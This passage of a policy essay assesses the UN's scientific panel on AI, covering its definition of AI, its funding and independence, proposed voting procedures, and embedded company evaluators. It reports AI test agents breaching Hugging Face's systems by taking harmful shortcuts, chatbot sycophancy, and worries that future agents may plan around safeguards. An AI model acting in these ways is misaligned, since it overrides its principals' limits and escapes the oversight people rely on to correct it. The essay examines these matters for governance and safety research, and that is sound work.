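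The panel was less careful about loss of control, where experts disagree most. It wrote that the risk "grows significantly" as systems gain more freedom to act, but didn't mention that some experts find the scenario implausible. It also gave seven examples of areas where it couldn't yet draw confident conclusions, including AI's effects on jobs and on the making of biological weapons, but loss of control wasn't among them.

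A general disclaimer covers everything else. The members affirm "broad, but not unilateral, agreement" (presumably meaning "unanimous"), and none has to endorse every point. This is better than pretending to be unanimous, but readers can't tell which points members disputed, or whether "broad" means 39 members or 25. In 1990 the IPCC's scientists at least told governments which findings they were certain of and which they had only calculated with models.

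The report's presenters used stronger language than the report itself. Maria Ressa, the Nobel Prize-winning journalist who co-chairs the panel with Bengio, said in its press release that the forces driving AI forward "are not the forces that will deliver its benefits" (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). Guterres urged leaders to act "without delay".

Governments met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July for the first Global Dialogue, five days after the report came out, and more than 30 panel members planned to attend. If a government that had relied on its own experts, or on a company's, began to argue from the panel's findings instead, that would mean more than praise from delegates, most of whose governments had just voted for the panel.

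### Who is missing from the definition of AI

One criticism of the July report was about its definition of AI. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, compared the panel's description of AI with three older ones and found that the people who build the systems had gradually dropped out:

| Definition | Where the system's objectives come from | Is the system "designed"? |
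|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2019 | People define them | Yes |
| OECD, 2023 | They may be "explicit or implicit" | No |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | They may be "explicit or implicit" | Yes |
| UN AI Panel, 2026 | No mention of objectives | No |

The panel describes AI systems as machines that "perceive, learn and act". Salvaggio thinks this wording affects where officials look for a remedy. For example, the panel wrote that chatbots "have developed sycophancy", meaning they flatter users and agree with them. In Salvaggio's version, companies trained the models on human ratings that strengthened this habit, and executives released them because their business depends on keeping users engaged. An official who reads only the panel's sentence might ask for better models rather than ask the company why it trained them that way.

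The panel's definition leaves these people out, but Salvaggio goes too far in calling them effectively absent from the report. The panel says that private firms make many of the decisions about training data, safeguards and release. It also names design and deployment decisions as the main drivers of harm, in a sentence that Salvaggio quotes with approval but calls fleeting. A short definition can't cover everything, and the OECD had already removed "human-defined" from its own definition three years earlier.

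The table also shows that such wording is still fairly easy to change. The EU put "designed" back within a year after the OECD removed it.

### How independent is the panel?

A week after the July report, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, asked how the panel protects itself from companies and governments. They didn't accuse anyone of misconduct. Dignum had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, so the criticism came from a supporter of the idea.

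The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is reasonably well protected from government control. Its members have promised not to take instructions from any government, and they had full discretion over the July report. The panel added in a press release that September, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), that its findings are "not subject to UN review or approval". Governments can still influence what it studies, since it has said it "stands ready" to take on tasks they set, but they can't rewrite its conclusions the way they can in an IPCC summary.

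The answer about money and industry is weaker. The panel named the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain as donors, along with the Omidyar Network Fund, whose wealth comes from the technology industry. It didn't disclose the amounts or conditions, and the report included no declarations of members' interests. Tucker and colleagues point out that the European Medicines Agency publishes such declarations for each of its experts, while the IPCC has a committee review them in confidence.

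In September, the journalist Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed AI companies it assessed. Such ties give governments an easy excuse to dismiss findings they dislike, though they don't show that anyone softened a finding, and the panel has been critical of the companies.

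Tucker and colleagues also question the panel's evidence. The panel warns that companies design most of the safety tests for their own products, but it relies heavily on test scores and forecasts from those companies or people close to them. One of their examples is METR's estimate of how fast the length of tasks AI can complete is doubling. METR is a nonprofit, but it needs the companies' cooperation for some of its work. The panel could have said more about how it allowed for this problem, but it had few better sources.

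Their complaint that the panel covers everyday harms much less thoroughly than catastrophic risk is harder to accept, because most of the report's main sections deal with concentrated power, neglected languages, unequal access, disinformation or human rights. The complaint applies better to the panel's next publication.

### The brief on loss of control

Between May and July 2026, AI agents being tested by OpenAI breached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The panel published its first thematic brief about the incident on 21 September, seven to twelve weeks after it ended. An intergovernmental panel would have been very unlikely to appoint its authors in that time.

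The panel released the brief quickly, as an "advance unedited version" while world leaders were gathering in New York, but Oweke notes that such briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the yearly report. In July the panel had listed the environment, child safety and governance instruments among likely subjects for briefs, but not loss of control. An event of this kind was a good reason to change the plan, though the change also suited Bengio's long-standing concerns.

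The panel relied on disclosures by both companies, an investigation by METR and wider research. In the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, it kept its findings about the incident apart from its discussion of the future:

- On the incident, Bengio said that three conditions for loss of control had come together in a real system: a goal that conflicted with what people intended, the ability to pursue it, and surroundings that allowed it.
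- On the future, the panel examined how the same mechanisms might cause worse failures in more capable agents. It gave no probability or date for a severe loss of control.

It added that stopping these agents doesn't show that people could stop more capable ones, and that uncertainty about the danger is not evidence of safety. It described how aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity manage their risks but didn't recommend a policy.

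The press release made a stronger claim, that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". That is a lot to conclude from one incident, even one that fits earlier research.

The panel improved on its July report by stating in the brief that some experts find outcomes such as human extinction plausible, that others dismiss them as highly unlikely, and that no reliable estimate exists. It also explained that words like "goal" and "cheat" were shorthand, and that the behaviour they described followed from "deliberate corporate choices about training, evaluation and deployment". The panel didn't present this explanation as a reply to Salvaggio, but it includes the people whose absence Salvaggio had noted.

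Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the panel presented an ordinary failure of security and oversight as a mystery about machines. In their view, the agents did what OpenAI had built them to do, because a system with a fixed goal, no legitimate way to reach it and weak rules will take harmful shortcuts. Governments could therefore hold the company liable without first settling any argument about catastrophe.

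The two sides disagree less than they seem to. In its press release, the panel gives neglect of basic cybersecurity as the default interpretation of the breach and the immediate lesson from it. And when many safety researchers say "misalignment," they mean something like a system that takes a harmful shortcut to the goal it was given. The two sides differ over whether the security failure or the system's behavior matters more. The breach would probably not have happened if OpenAI had secured its systems properly, whatever goals the agents had picked up in training, which supports the critics' view of who was responsible.

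The argument for liability applies less to later systems. Liability gives a company a reason to prevent harm, but the company still has to know how, and the panel worries that future agents may understand the safeguards and plan around them. The panel did discuss liability, including practical difficulties such as proving what caused the harm and covering losses too large for one firm to pay. But Tucker and colleagues are right that it gave far more space to technical issues.

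### Early signs of a framing

The UN panel built its case for action around the "evidence dilemma", a phrase that Bengio's team had already used in the safety report, and it cites that report for at least six separate points. Advocates of a common vocabulary want this kind of overlap, but it also means that a government that finds the same conclusion in both reports shouldn't count it as two independent opinions.

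The two reports still define other terms differently, including loss of control. The safety report's definition requires that regaining control be very difficult or impossible, while the September brief's requires only that people "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" the system. An agent that escapes for a weekend before engineers shut it down might therefore meet only the brief's definition. Two officials who had read different reports could disagree about whether loss of control has ever happened, even though Bengio helped lead the work on both.

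The July report and the September brief can't show whether the UN panel is bringing experts closer together. The members agreed on two texts, but they may have agreed already, or conceded points to save time. The members serve until February 2029, and the UN turned down more than 2,500 other candidates. Researchers could ask both groups the same questions about AI risk now and again in 2029. The unsuccessful candidates would make an unusually good comparison because they were considered for the same panel. If the members' views converged faster than theirs, the panel would deserve some of the credit.

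It is also too early to tell whether the panel's definition of AI is locked in. The panel's next annual report is due for the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. If the members keep the definition, that may only mean they think Salvaggio is wrong. The definition would become hard to change once others depended on it, for example if a government had copied it into law, but Salvaggio doesn't name a government that has.

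## How to design an AI panel that can correct itself

The General Assembly left the UN AI Panel's rules of procedure open, so there is still time to change how the panel works. How easily the panel can correct its reports depends largely on who must approve their wording, because the same people must also approve any correction.

### Who should control the text

In *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) argued that no single body could do the whole job of assessing AI. Involving every government takes years, and relying on peer-reviewed research leaves out the newest data, which companies hold. They proposed two reports. The UN would publish one every few years on AI's benefits and risks, with governments about as involved as they are in the IPCC. Independent scientists would write the other at least once a year, covering only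 the risks of the most advanced systems. This second report would have a permanent host, such as the OECD or the International Science Council. The two bodies could share advisers, but neither would have to wait for the other.

The UN AI Panel reports every year and no government approves its text, so the world now has two quick reports by independent experts and no slower one that governments have agreed to. Pouget and colleagues had warned against this because they thought a purely scientific UN process might cover the gravest risks less fully than a specialised report, while giving up the political legitimacy that the UN is best placed to provide.

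*AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025), an Oxford submission to the UN negotiations, proposes a single body meant to combine speed and legitimacy. A committee of 15 to 20 experts would draft the yearly report, and a council of 40 governments would vote on it. The experts' wording would stand unless two thirds of the council voted to change it, and any government could add a dissenting footnote. If all 40 voted, changing a sentence would take 27 votes, while 14 governments could block approval of the whole report.

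This would stop one stubborn government from blocking a finding, but under the Oxford plan 27 governments could still overrule the experts. The bloc of developing countries in the UN negotiations has 134 of the UN's 193 members. With the same share of the council, it would hold about 28 seats, enough to rewrite any sentence, though so many governments would seldom agree about AI. The IPCC's scientists can refuse a change that contradicts the science, as *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* points out, and giving the Oxford plan's experts the same right would keep governments from overruling them on the science.

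Rishi Bommasani's *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* proposes starting with researchers instead of governments. The conference would try out a year-round working group, a special track for papers on where researchers agree, and debates with surveys before and after. Bommasani suggests starting with technical questions, such as which tests of AI models are trustworthy. The surveys are the best part of the plan because they could show whether discussion changes anyone's mind. The main drawback is that NeurIPS gets much of its money from the AI industry.

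Bommasani expects people to object that AI researchers disagree too much, and replies that climate scientists also "vehemently disagreed" before the IPCC brought them together. The history doesn't support this very well, because Charney's group had agreed on the main estimate nine years before the IPCC existed. Bommasani also argues, more convincingly, that people who disagree about which risks matter most can still agree on how to measure them.

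Tony Oweke, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, describes the trade-off behind all voting rules but doesn't propose one. Too much government involvement damages a panel's scientific credibility, while complete isolation makes its findings irrelevant to policy. The IPCC and IPBES manage this by giving governments and experts separate tasks, but this is slow, taking about three years per cycle even for IPBES. Oweke also warns that the UN's own agencies compete for mandates and shrinking donations, which is why governments wanted them to give the panel only administrative help.

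These proposals are less independent of one another than they look, because Robert Trager of Oxford co-wrote the Oxford submission, the plan for two reports and the 2023 proposal for a Commission on Frontier AI.

### One finding, three procedures

Suppose a panel drafts this sentence about AI agents:

*AI agents have probably helped one leading company to improve its models about twice as fast as before (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times as fast), but the company has withheld most of the evidence.*

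The sentence is invented, but the figures come from METR's study of Anthropic. The finding is disputable because METR reported that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to interpret the evidence.

Small changes in wording would matter a lot. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, writes that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR calculated from the private version of the same report that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. "Not yet 2" and "about 2" both describe 1.97 accurately, but a minister would probably find the second more worrying.

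During line-by-line approval, one government objects to a number that outsiders can't check. Another, which hopes to build its own AI industry, thinks the sentence sounds like a warning. A third wants it stronger. The authors can refuse changes that contradict the evidence, but hardly any wording contradicts a range as wide as 1.3 to 3. After some hours, the delegates agree that "AI agents may be contributing to faster AI development, although the extent remains uncertain".

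No government present can easily deny this later. But the summary no longer includes the figure or the reason for the uncertainty, though the full chapter would still contain both. Omitting the reason matters because governments could address it by asking for the evidence.

The agreement may also be less broad than it looks. Hughes's *Understanding lessons from the IPCC to inform AMR panel*, a report to help design a panel on drug-resistant infections, finds that only about 40 of the IPCC's 195 member governments actively take part in approving its texts. Delegates from poorer countries, whose travel the IPCC pays for, have had to leave before the end when meetings overran. The IPCC's rules do let a government ask for its differing view to be recorded, so readers might still see some of the dispute.

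Of the 40 governments on the council, 22 vote to delete the figure. That is a majority but five votes short of the two-thirds required, so the sentence stays. Three of the 22 add a footnote rejecting any estimate that independent scientists can't check, and readers see both the number and the objection. Five more votes would have removed the figure, even if every expert on the committee supported it.

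**An expert-only text.** Of the panel's 40 members, 28 accept the sentence, while the other 12 think more computing power explains most of the speed-up. If the panel relies on a general disclaimer, as the UN AI Panel did in July, readers see one fairly confident sentence and don't learn that 12 members disagree. If it prints both views with their reasons, readers learn about the disagreement and what evidence might settle it, namely how much computing power the company used. Either way, no government has accepted the text, so a negotiator who dislikes the finding can call it the opinion of 28 people.

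| Procedure | Does the figure survive? | Does the dissent survive? | Which governments have accepted the text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line-by-line approval | Only in the full chapter | Only if a government asks | All those present |
| Two-thirds vote | Yes, unless 27 of 40 vote to change it | Yes, in governments' footnotes | At least 27 of 40 |
| Experts only | Yes | Only if the members choose to print it | None |

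The expert-only text is the best of the three for a subject that changes as fast as AI, because the experts can correct it without reopening a negotiation. Governments could still add footnotes, but they could not change the text.

The best objection to leaving out government approval comes from Bert Bolin, who argued that governments don't trust assessments they haven't worked on. Letting them comment on drafts and suggest questions would partly answer this, since Hughes reports that reviewing a draft already gives officials some sense of ownership. Approval may also achieve less than expected, because Hai found that governments still argue about findings that scientists consider certain.

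### A date for changing the terms

An AI panel could set a fixed date for reviewing its own definitions and chapter headings, as the ozone treaty did for its controls. The end of the members' terms would be a sensible date, because new members have less reason to defend their predecessors' choices. For the UN AI Panel, that is February 2029. It would help to ask an outside group for alternatives before the review, since outsiders did the work that finally narrowed the estimated range for climate sensitivity.

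Numerical limits need updating more often than every three years. Most proposed AI treaties would apply to models trained with more than a set amount of computing, and *International Agreements on AI Safety* lists suggestions from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a 10,000-fold range. One draft treaty would have governments review the limit at least once a year, and two other researchers want revisions as often as every couple of months. A panel that publishes any such limit could include an expiry date.

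Changing a term's definition makes findings from different years hard to compare. If the panel redefined "loss of control" in 2029, nobody could say whether cases had become more common since 2026. Reporting under both definitions for a few years would solve most of this problem, but it would make the tables longer and more confusing.

Lobbying is a harder problem, because a scheduled review gives companies and governments an occasion to push for a weaker definition. That is a good reason to leave the decision to the experts. A review also doesn't change laws that have already copied the old terms. Legislators could refer to the panel's current definition instead of copying it, but many would dislike letting an outside body change what their law means.

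### Disagreement, with its reasons

The panel could ask members to answer the main questions privately before and after discussing them, to keep them from following whoever speaks first. The report would state how many members held each view each time, and the main reason for each view. Readers could then see how far members had agreed independently and what discussion had changed.

The reasons for dissent matter as much as the number of dissenters. When the interim safety report came out in 2024, Ireland's representative on its advisory panel published a short dissent, which Pouget and colleagues quote, expressing concern that the general tone was "excessively negative". It's encouraging that the dissent didn't delay the report, but other scientists could test a dissent more easily if it disputed a particular forecast and gave evidence, since there is little to check in a complaint about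 tone.

Printing every view makes a report longer and harder to quote. It also helps people who want delay, because a company can cite the two members who doubt a danger and ignore the other 38. Tobacco companies could have used such a report this way. Printing how many members hold each view gives some protection, since journalists can see how small the minority is.

Morse and colleagues recommend including "all credible positions", but somebody has to decide which positions are credible. A survey of the whole field, like the ones Bommasani proposes for NeurIPS, would at least show whether a view that is rare on the panel is also rare outside it.

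### Advice, rules and engineers

Unlike UNSCEAR, the IPCC didn't separate its assessments from rule-making at first, because its responses group also discussed what a treaty might contain. According to Hughes, that job passed to a separate negotiating committee in 1990, and the IPCC's leaders have worked hard to keep assessment and negotiation apart ever since. They haven't fully succeeded. For example, the IPCC had to assess the goal of limiting warming to 1.5°C after negotiators adopted it.

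An AI panel will face the same pressure over thresholds. Morse and colleagues want one of their working groups to agree on a definition of risk and suggest possible thresholds, which comes close to writing rules. A more cautious panel would describe what each threshold would cover and what it would miss. In 2023, for instance, President Biden ordered developers to report safety test results for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A panel could list the dangerous abilities that models below this threshold already have, and let governments decide whether it is too high.

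Officials who need an estimate quickly would find this frustrating. Governments shouldn't delay rules just because the panel has no part in making them. Controls would give companies a reason to send the panel good engineers, as they did with ozone.

Those engineers would belong on a separate technical panel, like the one under the ozone treaty. It could answer practical questions, such as how quickly a company can shut down thousands of agents, or how much a safeguard adds to the cost of running a model. Morse and colleagues would bar people with current industry ties from the main committee and allow up to three in each working group of 15 to 20. They would also set up an industry council to meet the experts at least three times a year. Their plan limits the companies' influence, but three engineers per group are probably too few to check rivals' claims the way engineers did on the ozone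 panel.

For AI, the nearest equivalents of the companies that used CFCs are banks, hospitals and security firms, which buy models and suffer when those models fail. These buyers know little about how a model was trained, so the panel would also need some engineers from the developers.

No industry representatives should be in the room if governments negotiate a text. At an IPCC approval session in 1995, observers saw the Global Climate Coalition, an American industry group, dealing with the Saudi and Kuwaiti delegations in ways that seemed to delay the meeting. Hughes says the IPCC limited this kind of participation afterwards.

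### Updates and research gaps

Morse and colleagues suggest that each working group publish a report and then an update six months later, with extra reports on urgent topics. If the UN AI Panel added a regular schedule to its occasional briefs, it would have to report even when nothing dramatic had happened.

Briefs written quickly get less review, and one written soon after a frightening incident may have a lasting effect on how officials see the whole problem. To guard against this, the panel could require each annual report to confirm, correct or withdraw every main finding in the previous year's briefs. This would be tedious to write, but a minister who had read only the brief could check whether its findings still held.

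Naming research gaps is one of the more useful things a panel can do. Hughes credits the IPCC with a significant increase in investment in climate research, and says that its lists of gaps can direct funding. IPCC authors have written some of the missing papers together, in time to use them in the final report. This is efficient, but the people who identify the gaps may then benefit from doing the research to fill them.

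The sceptics' worry that research money reinforces a panel's categories also applies to the research gaps it lists. It would help to invite outsiders to propose gaps, especially people from countries with little AI research. Funders could also reserve some money for questions that nobody has listed. They would waste part of it, since some of those questions were left out for good reason.

### Access to company evidence

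Pouget and colleagues proposed that trusted intermediaries collect data from companies, remove or combine the sensitive parts, and pass on the result. They thought national AI safety institutes could do this. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work inside the companies. These evaluators could serve a similar purpose.

Testing a finished model from outside can miss a lot. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the example of the Hugging Face breach, which arose in development long before the version that outsiders usually test. Companies also use new models internally long before release. Some risks depend on a company's own controls, such as whether its monitoring covers every agent.

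Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had started giving a METR team much the same access as its employees. Anthropic can't veto the team's reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified.

Anthropic had a broader right to redact METR's November study of how fast Anthropic's research was moving, and could remove anything that wasn't public. In return, METR could disclose that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing.

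OpenAI followed in November with four groups, named in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Two of the groups have described their work:

- Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine human control, during training, testing and internal use. In Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the group calls its right to explain the limits of its work publicly an essential part of the deal.
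- Transluce has six weeks to judge how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and similar behaviour, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside researchers "employee level" access. OpenAI's pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that the pilot falls short of the promise, but thinks OpenAI picked credible partners and deserves some credit because nobody forced it to run the pilot.

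These arrangements are voluntary, which is also their weakness. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR also shares a research centre with employees of AI companies, and some of its staff have close social ties to them, as METR discloses. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would probably have to give up the audit. Anthropic wants its evaluators to hold no shares in the company, but that doesn't address conflicts of interest that come from friendships.

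An international panel could still use what these evaluators find, if it told readers what kind of evidence each claim relies on:

1. evidence that anyone can check;
2. evidence that an outside evaluator has seen but can't publish;
3. the company's word alone.

METR already does part of this. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, an earlier review of an Anthropic report, METR tried to mark each place where nonpublic evidence had influenced its conclusions. The panel could also ask for a second evaluator to read the same files.

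The best objection is that the panel would lend the UN's authority to claims that most scientists can't examine. The labels would help careful readers, but newspapers would probably leave them out. Yet if the panel ignored the hidden evidence, it would assess last year's systems from published papers while the companies had better information.

Bolin's point about trust also applies to evaluators. An official in Beijing or Nairobi has little reason to rely on an American nonprofit's assessment of an American company's secrets. Evaluators from several countries would be more convincing, if the US government gave them access.
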